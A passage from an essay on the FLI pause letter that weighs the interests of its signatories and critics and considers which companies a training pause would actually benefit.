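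Mitchell had a different interest in mind when she told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". She was worried about whose concerns would get attention. FLI answered in its FAQ that present and future harms were not mutually exclusive and that it had supported the EU's AI Act. Many of the signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec were also worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. They shared more of Mitchell's concerns than one would expect from the letter's reputation, but the public mostly heard from Musk and Tegmark.

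The letter's critics also had interests. Gomez, Pichai and Hoffman all ran or promoted AI companies. Daniel Castro, who warned that a pause would give China an advantage, spoke for a think tank with industry funding. Anyone who rejects the letter because of Musk's business would have to reject the critics' arguments for the same reason.

Motives matter most when people have to take someone's word for something, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is, and much less when they can examine the argument themselves. Musk's motives for signing would not have changed how six months without large training runs affected OpenAI and its rivals. Suspicion can still help people decide what to check, and it led Spinellis to ask a good question about where FLI had set the limit.

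Which companies gain could also depend on the kind of pause. One of the objections Mowshowitz considered reasonable was that government enforcement would lock in the current winners. OpenAI would then have benefited, the opposite of what Spinellis expected from the six-month pause.
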